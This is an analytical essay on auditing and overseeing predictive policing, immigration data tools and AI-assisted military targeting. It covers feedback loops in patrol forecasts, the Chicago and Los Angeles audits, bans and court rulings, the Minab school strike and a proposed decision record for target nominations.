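Suppose two districts, North and South, have the same amount of crime, and residents of each report 40 offences a month. The existing records happen to show 51 offences in North and 49 in South, so the program sends the one spare patrol car to North. There the crew finds ten more offences a month that nobody would have reported, such as drug possession. North's record now grows by 50 offences a month, and South's by 40. After a year the totals are 651 and 529, and North appears to have 23% more crime. The program never sent the car to South because North's total was always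 higher.

Ensign and colleagues prove a stronger result for a simplified force with one officer and two areas. Each day the officer goes to one area, chosen at random with odds that depend on the offences recorded in each area so far. If a visit has a 10% chance of uncovering a crime in area A and an 11% chance in area B, and police learn of crime only by finding it themselves, the officer eventually goes only to B. A fair split would send about 48% of patrols to A.

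Residents' reports weaken this loop because they arrive from both areas wherever the officer happens to be. Putting the same crime rates into the paper's formula gives these long-run results:

| Weight of residents' reports in the data | Share of patrols sent to area A |
|---:|---:|
| 0% | 0% |
| 1% | 9% |
| 5% | 29% |
| 50% | 46% |
| 100% | 48% |

The loop is therefore most dangerous for offences that police mostly discover themselves. In 2016, Kristian Lum and William Isaac simulated the use of PredPol against drug crime in Oakland, California. Ensign and colleagues summarise the result: the program repeatedly sent police back to the same neighbourhoods, and its forecasts moved far from the true pattern of drug use. Los Angeles used PredPol for car theft and theft from cars, which owners often report, so the loop was probably much weaker there.

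An overseer should ask what share of a system's data comes from offences that officers discovered themselves. The developer can then leave those offences out, or give less weight to the ones found where patrols were already most likely to go. The data will still be incomplete, because people report fewer than half of violent crimes in the United States, and some groups report more than others.

Scoring people can also create a feedback loop. Under the Los Angeles points system, officers could seek out someone on the list and file a record of the contact, which could add a point to that person's score. The department said it counted only contacts connected to a gun, but none of the documents it gave the inspector general defined that connection.

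### Chicago's list of people at risk

Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood (2016), in *Predictions put into practice*, evaluated the first version of the Chicago list for the RAND Corporation, a research institute. In March 2013 the police put 426 people on the list and told district commanders to do something to prevent violence involving them. Some people with similarly high scores had been left off, so the researchers could build a comparison group, weighted to match the listed people in age, arrests and links to homicide victims.

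After a year, the people on the list were no less likely to have been shot or killed than a matched comparison group, and the list had not changed the city's homicide trend. However, police were 2.88 times as likely to arrest them for a shooting, an estimate based on only nine people arrested from the list and five from the comparison group. The police attributed the higher arrest rate to officers looking through the list for suspects after a shooting, although the list was meant partly to protect likely victims.

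The list also shows how hard it is to predict rare events. Three of the 426 people on it died by homicide that year, a rate 233 times that of residents with no criminal record. But the city had 405 homicide victims in all, so the list missed more than 99% of them. The developers later said that 29% of the top 400 people in a newer version were involved in gun violence within 18 months, but RAND's study did not test that claim.

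Commanders received almost no guidance about what to do with the names. In more than two-thirds of the management presentations the researchers observed, nobody mentioned the list. Most districts simply told officers to make more contact with the people on it. The way police responded to the list may therefore explain the failure to reduce shootings as much as the predictions do.

When RAND published its results, the police said they were already using version 5. Four years later, the City of Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020) found that nobody had evaluated versions 2 to 5. By July 2018 the list had grown from 426 names to 399,412, because everyone arrested in a four-year period received a score. That could include a driver arrested for speeding but not a gunshot victim with no arrests.

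The scores were not updated from August 2016 to January 2019. They counted arrests that had ended without a conviction. People whom police warned because of their score could face harsher charges if arrested again. Staff also misunderstood what a score meant. About 16% of the people with a score were confirmed gang members, but one district commander put the share at about 95%, and an intelligence officer thought all of them were gang members.

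Senior police staff told the inspector general that no outside agency could see the scores, but the county sheriff had access under a signed agreement, prosecutors sometimes received scores with case records, and the mayor's office sometimes got them in email briefings. The inspector general could correct the staff's claim only by checking the records and interviewing people at other agencies.

The police closed the programme on 1 November 2019, a month after the federal grant ran out and almost three months before the audit report, so the audit did not end it. They had told the inspector general in August that they would close it. They had never obtained the algorithm from the university team that built it, so they could not have continued without that team. The inspector general contributed mainly to what came next, telling the department to delete the scores, cut off outside access and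 treat arrests and convictions differently in any future model.

### The Los Angeles audit

Los Angeles audited its systems while they were still running. The Stop LAPD Spying Coalition, a local campaign group, asked for a review in 2018, according to MuckRock's *Eight years in, LAPD can’t measure PredPol’s effect on crime*. The civilian board that governs the police then ordered one. The department suspended its list of "chronic offenders" in August 2018, before the inspector general had reported.

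The Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General's *Review of Selected Los Angeles Police Department Data-Driven Policing Strategies* (2019) found that 112 of the 637 people in the offender database had no points. Among the people with detailed scores, 44% had at most one arrest for violent crime, although the programme was supposed to target the most violent offenders. In five of the eight police areas the inspectors visited, officers picked some people through informal referrals, and two areas did not use the points system.

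Black and Latino people made up 84% of the active list. The inspector general noted that this was close to their 83% share of arrests for serious violent crime. The comparison is useful but limited, because arrests depend partly on where police go.

The audit also found that not every area followed a safeguard for people on the list. The city's lawyers had approved a bulletin format with a warning that being on the list was not a reason to stop or arrest someone. Only nine of the 16 areas that sent bulletins to the inspector general used that format. One area had told officers in its bulletins to stop the listed person.

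Most people on the list may have noticed little. In about 70% of the recorded attempts to check on or contact someone, officers could not find the person. The inspector general linked one complaint and one lower-level use of force to the programme, but could not tell whether the programme was behind some of the recorded activity, about half of the total.

The data on place-based patrols was no better. LASER also had zones where police were supposed to be visible, and three of them contained police buildings. Cars parked there accounted for up to a third of the patrol time credited to the programme in 2018. For PredPol, 74% of the 24,247 visits recorded in January 2019 lasted less than a minute, so most were probably officers driving past. One tracking system recorded 3,877 hours in one area, while another recorded 901 hours there for the same year. The inspector general concluded that these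 records could not show whether PredPol reduced crime.

Even with full access to the records, the inspectors could not answer the main question. The patrol data was unreliable, and they cited no controlled comparison that covered the programmes' routine use across the city. A field trial of PredPol, discussed below, had covered only three of the city's 21 police areas. An overseer has to require reliable records and a continuing comparison before a system starts, because a later audit cannot recreate them.

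The audit nevertheless had an effect. In 2019 the police announced that they would stop collecting information on likely offenders and rework the place-based programmes, Courthouse News reported. CBS News called the closure of LASER a rare reversal for the department, which kept PredPol. Seven months after the audit, police chief Michel Moore announced changes to PredPol but defended location-based strategies, according to the Los Angeles Times (2019). He dropped PredPol in April 2020, citing financial constraints, although the inspector general had recorded a year earlier that the company provided it free.

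### Checking 23,631 forecasts in Plainfield

Journalists carried out the most direct test of a forecasting program. The Markup, a news site that investigates technology, found PredPol's forecasts for dozens of cities on an unprotected server. *Crime Prediction Software Promised to Be Free of Biases* (2021) reported that the fewer White residents an area had, the more likely the program was to predict crime there. That disparity alone does not show that the forecasts were wrong. To check the forecasts' accuracy, the reporters needed to know which of the flagged areas police had visited, because a patrol might have prevented the predicted crime.

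Only Plainfield, New Jersey, supplied enough patrol records for the analysis in The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023). The reporters started with 23,760 forecasts from February to December 2018 and excluded the 129 in which an officer had visited the box. They counted a forecast as correct if someone reported the predicted type of crime in that box during the shift of about 11 hours. They enlarged each box to 600 feet square to make the test more lenient.

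Of 5,722 forecasts of robbery or aggravated assault, 32 (0.6%) were correct. For burglary, the rate was 0.1%. Across all the crime types it covered, the program predicted 34 of 336 reported crimes, about 10%.

By a rough estimate, the program did about ten times better than chance at predicting robberies and assaults, but only two or three times better for burglaries. Plainfield covers about six square miles, so a randomly chosen box and shift would have contained one of the 139 reported robberies and assaults about 0.05% of the time. The Markup's conclusion that the program was only slightly better than throwing darts at a map therefore seems too harsh for robbery and assault. A fairer comparison would be with an experienced sergeant who already knows the high-crime corners, but nobody has published one for Plainfield.

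The forecasts were better than chance but not useful. An officer would have had to watch about 180 boxes, each for a whole shift, to be present for one correctly forecast robbery or assault. Captain David Guarino said the department rarely if ever used the program, according to The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023). The department had paid $20,500 for the first year, money Guarino thought might have been better spent on a summer mentoring scheme for children.

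### The police case for forecasting

Police have a good reason to concentrate on certain places. In a Seattle study that The Markup cites, half of all reported crime over 14 years took place on 4.5% of the city's blocks. Saunders and colleagues say that research on sending extra patrols to such blocks is among the most favourable in criminology. A department with too few officers has to choose where to send them, and a written formula is easier for an outsider to inspect than a commander's hunch.

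The best evidence for the software itself comes from field trials in Los Angeles and Kent, England. According to a summary by the Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General, crime was almost twice as likely in the places the algorithm picked as in those human analysts picked, and patrols in the algorithm's places cut expected crime by 7.4%, twice the reduction in the analysts' places. A second study of the same trial found no significant change in the proportion of minority residents among those arrested.

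Developers of the software co-wrote the first study, and another trial did not reproduce its success. *Evaluation of the Shreveport Predictive Policing Experiment*, by Hunt, Saunders and Hollywood, compared predictive policing with ordinary hot-spot mapping in Shreveport, Louisiana. Predictive policing did not reduce property crime relative to hot-spot mapping. The test may have been too small to detect an effect, and some districts did not carry out the programme as planned.

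The evidence that LASER succeeded is weaker. The department's research partner reported that homicides in one police area fell from 36 in 2011 to 16 in 2012. But the partner had helped design the programme and received about $413,000 of its roughly $900,000 in federal money. Homicides in a single area can also change from one year to the next for many reasons.

Together these results support place-based forecasts as a modest aid to patrol planning, but give little support to scores for individuals. The strongest use may be to guide changes to the places themselves, rather than extra patrols. In Newark, New Jersey, an analysis linked many aggravated assaults to vacant lots. A housing organisation used the data to choose sites for affordable homes, and community groups turned some city-owned lots into well-lit green spaces, as The Markup reports.

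### Approval before purchase, and bans

An audit usually starts after a department has bought a system, but a city ordinance can require permission first. Oakland, which set up a Privacy Advisory Commission of residents in 2016, passed such an ordinance for surveillance tools in 2018. A department that wants a tool must write an impact report and a use policy. The commission reviews both in public and makes a recommendation to the elected council, which decides. Departments must then report on each tool every year, which gives the council a chance to withdraw its permission.

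The arrangement gives residents information early, but the commission only advises. In December 2025 the council approved a large contract with Flock Safety for licence-plate cameras, although the commission had recommended against it. The decision was legal, and councillors had to make it in public, knowing the objections.

In 2011, Santa Cruz, California, became one of the first cities to use PredPol. Its police chief suspended the program in 2017, and in June 2020 the city council voted unanimously to ban predictive policing, making Santa Cruz the first American city to do so. The council can lift the ban if it finds that a tool has sound scientific support, protects civil rights and will not perpetuate bias. Oakland also banned predictive policing in early 2021.

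Bans are quick to enforce because nobody has to measure error rates. But they depend on how they define the banned tool, so a supplier can sell the next product as something else. Bans also work most easily where police have already lost interest in the tool, as they had in Santa Cruz.

### An ethics committee in the West Midlands

In 2019, West Midlands Police, which covers Birmingham, and its elected police commissioner set up an ethics committee of outside experts and residents to examine data projects during development. The committee cannot veto a project, but it publishes its papers and minutes.

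Its best-known case concerned a model meant to predict who would commit serious violence with a gun or knife within two years. The developers had reported accuracy of up to 75%. In 2020, before police had used the model on anyone, the developers disclosed a coding error, and the corrected figure for the West Midlands was between 14% and 19%. The committee unanimously declined to support further work on the model in that form.

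The developers found the error, not the committee, but they had to explain it to outsiders before the tool went into use, and the public could read the result. If such a committee is not required to publish, its influence depends on the force's willingness to listen.

### What two courts required

In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague stopped SyRI, a Dutch system that combined government records on tax, benefits, housing and work to flag possible fraudsters for investigation. The authorities had used it in poorer neighbourhoods. Civil liberties groups, a trade union federation and two writers brought the case.

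The Dutch state refused to disclose SyRI's risk model. The court held that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights, because neither the court nor the people affected could check how the system worked. The judges did not have to find that the model was inaccurate, which nobody outside the government could have shown. The government did not appeal.

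In February 2023, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled on laws in Hesse and Hamburg governing police data analysis. Hesse used a platform from Palantir, which builds the Maven Smart System, to search across police databases. Hamburg had not yet used its similar law. The court held that combining records can produce new information about people, including witnesses and others not under suspicion, and so interferes with their rights more than the original data collection did.

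Police may still use such tools, but the more kinds of data a system combines and the more freely its software looks for patterns, the more serious and specific the danger must be. The court struck down Hamburg's provision and gave Hesse until the end of September 2023 to rewrite its own.

These rulings set limits that an ethics committee could not have imposed, but they took years of litigation. They also left governments room to authorize similar systems under new or amended laws. Hesse changed its law and kept the software. Bavaria passed a law for its own Palantir-based platform in 2024, and campaigners challenged it in the constitutional court the following year. In the Netherlands, a broader law that critics call "Super SyRI" took effect in March 2025, covering data sharing between public bodies and some private partners.

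### Replacement tools under other names

Commercial products can return in a similar way. Geolitica, formerly PredPol, closed at the end of 2023. SoundThinking, formerly ShotSpotter, hired its engineers, acquired some of its intellectual property and moved its customers to a patrol platform called ResourceRouter. SoundThinking told The Markup that it did not buy Geolitica's crime-prediction code, but it had bought HunchLab, another forecasting company, in 2018. If a council had banned only "PredPol" by name, its police could still have received automated directions about where to patrol.

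Los Angeles replaced its old programmes with "data-informed, community-focused policing", which also directs officers to selected locations. Critics called this a rebrand, but the police said that working with residents made it different. A council can test such claims by defining a tool by what it does, for example "software that ranks people or places by expected crime". Any product that fits this definition would need a new application, whatever its name in the contract.

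### The European ban and the delayed duties

The EU AI Act contains the broadest ban. Since 2 February 2025 it has prohibited AI that assesses a person's risk of committing a crime "based solely" on profiling or on their personality traits and characteristics. Police may still use AI to support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime if that assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts linked directly to criminal activity.

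The word "solely" narrows the ban considerably. A force could argue that its system is exempt because the score also draws on arrests, or because an officer reviews each name, as a Chicago police unit did before it finalised the first list. The ban generally does not cover place-based forecasts. It also would not cover the first version of the Chicago model, because that version estimated who would become a victim, although officers later used its output to look for suspects.

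Other tools for predicting offending or assessing travellers count as high-risk and will need documented testing, logs and human oversight. These duties were originally due in August 2026, but the National Law Review, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), reports that an amendment has postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028. The earlier date covers the police and border uses that the Act lists. ETIAS and the EU's other large border databases have until the end of 2030. Until the duties apply, oversight will depend mainly on data-protection law, equality law and national courts.

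### British forecasting projects

The EU ban does not apply to police in Great Britain. In *Automated Racism* (2025), Amnesty International UK found that almost three-quarters of British police forces had used some form of predictive policing, mostly to predict where crime would happen. In August 2025 the government offered developers £4 million to build a map forecasting where crime is likely in England and Wales. It planned to have a working system by 2030.

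A second project shows that the public may learn little from a project's name. In April 2025 the civil liberties group Statewatch published documents about the Ministry of Justice's "homicide prediction project", which the ministry had renamed "sharing data to improve risk assessment". The project used police and official data on a very large number of people to study whether a model could better identify those likely to kill. The ministry said the work was only research and used data on people with at least one conviction. Statewatch said the documents suggested the project used a wider range of data, including records of self-harm and domestic abuse.

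The project was at the right stage for outside review, as the West Midlands case shows, even if the ministry is correct that it affected nobody's sentence or supervision. Parliament and the public learned of the project through freedom-of-information requests, more than two years after it began.

### Data systems in US immigration enforcement

Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) has used software to inform detention decisions for over a decade. Its Risk Classification Assessment scored people's danger to the public and risk of flight, then recommended detention or release. In 2017, ICE changed the tool so that it no longer recommended release. The New York Civil Liberties Union and a public-defender group sued in 2020, alleging that the New York office had released about 47% of people rated low-risk by the tool before the change and about 3% afterward. A federal judge ordered the office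 to assess people individually.

This case shows that checking a score's accuracy is not enough. The agency had changed what the software did with the risk assessment, so even a perfect assessment would have produced the same result. Overseers need a system's change history as well as its error rate.

ICE's newer tools combine more data. In April 2025 the agency gave Palantir a contract worth about $30 million for ImmigrationOS, a platform that helps staff choose whom to arrest and follow cases through to deportation. In January 2026 the news site 404 Media described another Palantir tool, ELITE, which shows possible targets on a map, with a file on each person. ELITE also scores how likely an address is to be current, and a wrong score could send officers to someone else's home.

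Federal inventories list some of these systems, so outsiders know they exist. But in March 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed most of the staff of its civil rights office and of two ombudsman offices, which had handled complaints about detention and immigration cases. Courts have become the main outside check. After a group of states sued, a federal judge in August 2025 temporarily barred immigration authorities from using those states' data on Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. In late December he allowed the authorities to use basic details such as addresses, but not medical information.

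### Which instruments could apply to armed forces

The database audit would transfer most easily. A cleared inspector could search a list of nominated targets for entries with no supporting evidence, as the Los Angeles inspectors found people with no points. The inspector could also compare what a ministry says about access with the user records.

The feedback loop needs particular attention in war. Drones are likely to spend more time over districts where analysts have already found targets, so analysts are likely to find more there. In the model of two police areas, residents' reports kept the forecasts close to reality. An army often has few such reports from hostile territory, so its data may resemble the top rows of the table. An overseer could ask the army to assign some surveillance at random and compare the results with the software's forecasts.

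Approval before purchase would also work with a national legislature in place of a city council. The force would submit an impact report and a use policy, parts of which could stay secret, and the legislature would withhold funding until it had approved both. Oakland's rule that residents can comment beforehand would apply only to the public parts. An ethics committee could work in the same way if a law required it to publish and guaranteed it a say before a system was fielded.

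Local bans depend on powers that have no military equivalent. Santa Cruz could stop using PredPol because its council controls the police budget and answers to voters who live with the results. People living under military drones do not vote for the government that operates them. A national parliament could ban a type of targeting software, but it would have to weigh the risk that an enemy would keep using its own.

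Court rulings are the hardest to transfer. The SyRI claimants lived in the country whose law they challenged, and the human rights convention that protected them applied there without dispute. In the German case, people could challenge the laws without proving that police had searched for them. Relatives of someone killed abroad usually lack these advantages. In July 2025 the same German court rejected a complaint by two Yemeni men over American drone strikes that relied on the US air base at Ramstein, Germany. It accepted that Germany can have a duty to protect people abroad, but held that the conditions for one were not met.

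## Investigating civilian harm after a strike

Relatives of people killed in a foreign air strike can rarely take the case to court, so they depend on the attacking force to find out what happened. The force's inquiry, called a civilian harm assessment, also matters to overseers because a strike that kills the wrong people may expose a fault nobody had imagined. Exercises can measure only the mistakes that someone thought to plant in them.

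### How an assessment works

A full assessment has seven steps:

1. The command receives a report of harm from its own crews, the press, a relative or a monitoring group.
2. Staff match the report to a strike by place, time and weapon.
3. They gather evidence, ideally including witness interviews and a visit to the site.
4. They judge whether the strike probably harmed civilians.
5. They find out why it did.
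6. The state acknowledges the harm, and may pay or apologise.
7. The command corrects whatever went wrong.

A case can fail at the first step, when someone tries to submit evidence. After the US attack on Venezuela in January 2026, the monitoring group Airwars tried to send evidence of civilian casualties to Southern Command, the US headquarters for Latin America. The command had no mechanism for handling such reports, according to The Intercept's *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026). The Pentagon told Airwars to send the material to a different office.

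At the fourth step, US forces ask whether it is "more likely than not" that their operation caused the harm. For 2022, the US-led coalition in Iraq and Syria assessed 14 reports, 12 of them from Airwars, and rejected them all. The rejections may have been right, because local partners carried out most of the operations in Syria that year. But the official report gave no dates or places, so outsiders could not check them. Airwars had to ask for a list of its own cases, which it received in May 2024.

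The effort put into finding evidence matters more than the standard of proof. Amnesty International USA has complained that Pentagon investigations do not appear to include site visits or interviews with witnesses or survivors. New York Times reporters visited more than 100 casualty sites and concluded that the true toll was far higher than the 1,417 civilian deaths the military then acknowledged in its air war against Islamic State. Airwars counts at least 8,198 deaths from the coalition's actions in that war, while the coalition has admitted 1,437. Airwars relies partly on local reports, so its count will contain errors, but given what the Times reporters found, those errors are unlikely to explain a gap of more than five to one.

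Officials can also accept that a strike killed civilians without finding out why. In January 2017, a coalition strike in a crowded part of Mosul, Iraq, killed at least 15 civilians. The brief declassified assessment attributes the deaths to "unexpected collateral damage". It includes part of a survivor's interview with a newspaper but does not recommend an AR 15-6 investigation, the army's more thorough type of inquiry. An overseer who reads only such brief assessments can learn how many civilians died, but almost nothing about the targeting process.

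### The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. The two-storey school stood on land that had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard naval compound. The fullest account of what went wrong is a Bloomberg investigation, which the Los Angeles Times published as *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). It relies on unnamed officials who took part in the Pentagon's inquiry and said they could share only some of what they knew.

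Reported death tolls differ. In early March, Futurism reported 165 students and staff killed. Lawfare, writing while the inquiry was still under way, reported at least 175 dead, mainly schoolgirls. In September, Military Times reported at least 168 dead, citing UN and Iranian officials, with over 100 of them under 12. The Bloomberg investigation, also from September, reported more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children. The Pentagon has not published its findings, so there is no official American count.

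The first two steps of the assessment were easy. The deaths made news worldwide, and some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the United States was responsible. By early March a preliminary internal review had found that US forces had probably carried out the strike. The government has not said so publicly. President Trump suggested that Iran was to blame, and in a Fox News interview on 14 July he said he doubted that anyone would ever establish what had happened.

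American investigators could have established that the building was a school without visiting the town, which was hardly possible while the United States was bombing the country. Amnesty International's analysis of satellite images, which Military Times cites, found that a wall separating the school from the compound appeared between 2013 and 2016. The school had its own website and was active on social media. An image from 2018 shows painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground.

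### Why the school was on the target list

The main US military intelligence database still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. According to the Los Angeles Times, an analyst had noticed changes there as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to that database. The Decoder reports that the Defense Intelligence Agency, which runs the database and its long-delayed replacement, did not directly address the flaws when Bloomberg asked about them.

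Just Security refers to reporting that commanders bypassed warnings about outdated intelligence before the strike. That would be a different failure from an analyst's note never reaching them. If the note stayed in a separate system, the fault lies mainly with whoever left the two systems unconnected. If commanders saw a warning and went ahead, the fault is theirs, and it could be a crime. Both could be true if there was more than one warning. The public evidence is not enough to establish what happened, which is a strong reason to publish the inquiry's findings.

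Several checks might have caught the error. US doctrine includes an optional step called target vetting, in which analysts check the intelligence behind a target. According to The Decoder, a former senior intelligence official called it unthinkable to skip this step on the first day of a campaign. It is unclear whether anyone vetted the Minab target. Albergotti reports that nobody could say whether Central Command had asked for a comparison of old and new satellite images. Without that comparison, reviewers with outdated information had little reason to doubt the entry.

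No civilian-harm specialist reviewed the site either. Officials blamed staff cuts and a decision to keep the specialists out of planning. Such reviews were not mandatory but had become routine in recent years. A review might not have caught the error, but these specialists map the civilians around a target, and a school playground at this site was visible in satellite images.

In September 2026 a UN fact-finding mission examined the strike under the law of armed conflict and concluded that the United States had "failed in its obligation to do everything feasible to verify" the target, and that the failure went beyond negligence. According to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, the mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the US had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, in Minab and in a second strike that killed 22 people in Lamerd. The finding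 is not binding, and "reasonable grounds" is a much lower standard than a criminal court would apply.

### What is known about AI's part in Minab

Staff entered the site into the Maven Smart System with its outdated classification, and it became one of the recommended targets for the first day. Officials said staff used Maven to do in minutes much of the work of preparing target lists, which used to take hours. Some Central Command staff relied too much on the platform and expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Investigators did not know where that expectation came from.

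Palantir says that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding gaps in the intelligence, and that there is no evidence that its software was at fault. After the strike, it added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and looks for inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the function had already caught some anomalies. Palantir took the seventh step, changing the process, before anyone had published the cause, and outsiders cannot tell whether the change fixed the right fault.

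It is not publicly known how much Maven's ranking influenced the choice of the school, whether an image-recognition model examined a recent picture of it, or whether a language model played any part. In the days after the attack, the Pentagon refused to tell Futurism whether an AI system had suggested the target. Albergotti's sources that month blamed people and old information, not AI. Lawfare argues that the real problem was a deeply flawed process for selecting targets, whether or not it included AI.

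The evidence so far mostly supports that view, because the false entry was years old and people had failed to correct it. But the software let staff prepare a very large target list quickly, and some of them appear to have become less careful because they thought it was checking the data. Investigators who asked only whether the algorithm had malfunctioned would miss both effects.

### The unpublished inquiry

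The Pentagon's full investigation began in March. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, relaying a July CNN report, calls the investigation independent and says investigators interviewed service members involved in the strike. However, Admiral Brad Cooper, who ordered the investigation, heads Central Command, which carried out the strike. He told Congress in May that he was committed to transparency.

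As of mid-October the Pentagon had not published the report, although officials had described it as all but complete for several months. Hegseth's advisers planned to hold it until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The department said publicly that the investigation was still going on. A House proposal would require the Pentagon to give the final report to the armed services committee within 30 days of completion, but the department could avoid that deadline by never declaring the inquiry complete. A better rule would set the deadline from the date of the strike and require an interim report if the investigation was unfinished by then.

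The United States has therefore not publicly reached the sixth step. It can hardly apologise or pay for a strike when it has not publicly accepted responsibility for it.

### Why AI's contribution is hard to establish

An earlier case suggests that even a completed inquiry may leave AI's role unclear. On the night of 2 February 2024, the US struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. Schuyler Moore, then Central Command's chief technology officer, told Bloomberg that month that computer vision had helped identify targets. One of the strikes hit a parked car in Iraq and killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student standing a few metres away. The Pentagon later accepted that it had killed a civilian.

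Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) describes how a spokesperson responded when its reporters and The Independent asked whether AI had caused the error. The spokesperson first said that a comprehensive internal investigation had given "no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting process", then that the military had "no way of knowing" whether this was one of the strikes Moore had described.

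The two answers can both be true only if the first means that nobody had looked, which is plausible. Airwars has reviewed hundreds of US civilian harm assessments and reports that none examined the technology used to choose the target. Assessors ask what the weapon hit and who was there, and their forms were designed before software proposed targets. The title of the Airwars article is a question because the military's admission covers the death but not the use of AI.

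Al-Rawi's family received a letter of condolence dated 29 January 2025, almost a year after the strike. The letter did not explain how he died. His brother says the US military paid them nothing. The Iraqi Red Crescent offered 250,000 dinars, about £141, towards repairs to their house.

Intelligence agencies can label material produced with AI. The director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which took over part of Project Maven, has said that his agency uses AI so routinely that it created a standard disclosure for AI-generated intelligence products. But the label may be lost when an analyst copies a location from one of these products into a target file. The commander who approves the file may then see coordinates and a human colleague's name, but no sign that AI was used.

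Amnesty's Amanda Klasing proposed at a congressional hearing that the Pentagon state in its annual civilian-casualty report whether AI contributed to an incident. That would be an improvement, but a yes-or-no answer will soon be of little use, because it will always be yes if every target passes through Maven. Investigators need to know what the software did in the particular incident, and the military can record this only at the time.

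### A minimum decision record

A decision record stores what the software and its users did with one nomination. It needs at least eight entries for an investigator to be able to reconstruct the decision.

| Entry | What the force stores | What an investigator can find out |
|---|---|---|
| Data sources and dates | Every image, report and database entry used, with the date of collection and last check | Whether the information was out of date |
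| Model version | The exact version of each model, kept in working order | Whether engineers can reproduce the error |
| Output and confidence | The label, score or text as it appeared on the screen | What the software proposed, and how firmly |
| Alternatives shown | Other labels, targets and weapons on offer, with their ranking | Whether a safer choice was in view |
| Reviewer | Each person who approved the target, with their role | Whom to interview |
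| Time spent | When each reviewer opened and closed the file, and which sources they opened | Whether they examined the evidence |
| Changes made | Edits to the label, location, weapon or casualty estimate, with reasons | Whether a person fixed an error or introduced one |
| No-strike check | The version of the protected-sites list that staff searched, the time and the result | Whether the site was missing from the list or someone overrode it |

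Software can fill in most of this record automatically, leaving reviewers to type only their reasons for a change or an override, which should take little time. The force should also record the nominations that reviewers refused. Otherwise, an overseer cannot tell whether the same warning sign led to refusal in one case and approval in another. The force should immediately send a second copy of its records to an office outside the command, so that nobody under investigation can edit or lose that copy.

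An invented strike shows how the record would separate causes. A missile hits a walled yard listed in the target file as a depot for rocket launchers. The yard is actually a bus garage, and the strike kills 11 mechanics and drivers. An investigator could not tell from the wreckage alone which of these three failures had happened.

| | Stale data | Model error | Human error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age of newest image | Four years | Two days | Two days |
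| Output on the night | Launcher depot, 92% | Launcher depot, 92% | Launcher depot, 54%; bus garage, 41% |
| Same version, rerun on a current image | Bus garage, 95% | Launcher depot, 92% | Still undecided |
| Reviewer's actions | Six minutes, opened the image | Six minutes, opened the image | 25 seconds, opened nothing |

In the first case, the model could recognise a bus garage but was given an old image. The force should limit the age of images and search for other targets whose images are just as old. In the second, the image was current, but the model misclassified buses as launchers. Engineers would need to retrain it, and the force should suspend every pending nomination that relied on the same version.

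In the third case, the software flagged the target as doubtful and the reviewer approved it anyway. Before blaming the reviewer, the investigator should check how many files the reviewer handled during the shift. If it was 400, most of the responsibility lies with the commander who set the pace.

Real failures will often have more than one cause. The reviewer in the first case also looked at a four-year-old image for six minutes without questioning its age, perhaps because the screen did not display the date. Investigators can estimate how much each element contributed by changing one at a time and rerunning the model. On present evidence, Minab looks most like the first case, with an added failure to pass on the analyst's note.

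The method has limits. Joseph Chapa, a former officer and scholar of military ethics, told the same hearing that small changes in input can greatly change the output of statistical AI systems, and that it can be hard to reconstruct how complex ones reached a recommendation. A language model may also answer the same question differently each time. The force therefore has to keep the original output, and investigators should rerun the model many times and report how often the error recurs. Even a complete record cannot show what a reviewer was thinking, so investigators still need to interview people.

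Military officers might object that detailed logs would be valuable to an enemy and would make reviewers defensive. The security risk is manageable if only cleared investigators can open the logs, as is already the case with other targeting files. Reviewers who expect someone to read the file may take longer over a doubtful target, but armed forces usually say they want that caution. If commanders use the logs to punish every honest mistake, however, staff will avoid recording their doubts.

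### The US civilian harm programme since 2022

The United States had begun to build a system that could have held some of this information. In August 2022, a year after the mistaken drone strike in Kabul, the Pentagon issued a Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan with 133 actions under 11 objectives, all due by the end of September 2025. The plan created a steering committee of senior officials, a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence to train and advise the commands, and a data platform to record incidents in a standard form. ProPublica reports that the plan was also meant to place prevention specialists inside targeting teams.

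In a report dated 13 May, the Department of Defense Inspector General (2026) found that by February 2025 the department had issued a department-wide policy, revised its doctrine, hired dedicated staff and mostly completed at least six of the 11 objectives. (The report's main text counts seven, but its appendix lists six.) But the department had not fully implemented any of the 11 objectives by the planned finish date.

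Some of the problems predated the Trump administration. At least fourteen parts of the department had struggled to hire qualified people. The steering committee did not decide who was responsible for each action until December 2024, more than two years into the plan. The Joint Staff, which advises the military's most senior officer, had not set minimum standards for assessments, such as a list of questions every assessor should answer. Only a few commands had run exercises for their assessment teams.

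In February 2025 the acting policy chief and the Army secretary each proposed eliminating or sharply reducing the centre. In May the department asked Congress to repeal the law requiring the centre. Hegseth had announced no decision by April 2026, but officials acted as if he had. The steering committee, which had met seven times, did not meet after December 2024. One command had eliminated most of its civilian-harm staff and functions by March 2025.

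The Army stopped funding the data platform, which was due to enter use on 1 October 2025. It might not have been ready. The inspector general's summary describes it as on track, but the appendix says that users had found it unusable in testing. Still, the centre needed the platform for three of its nine legal purposes, and the department has not replaced it. In May 2026 Admiral Cooper said the US had no way to corroborate reports of strikes on hospitals and schools, and that he knew of one active civilian casualty investigation arising from 13,629 munitions. By then, Airwars had recorded hundreds of incidents in Iran, according to The Intercept.

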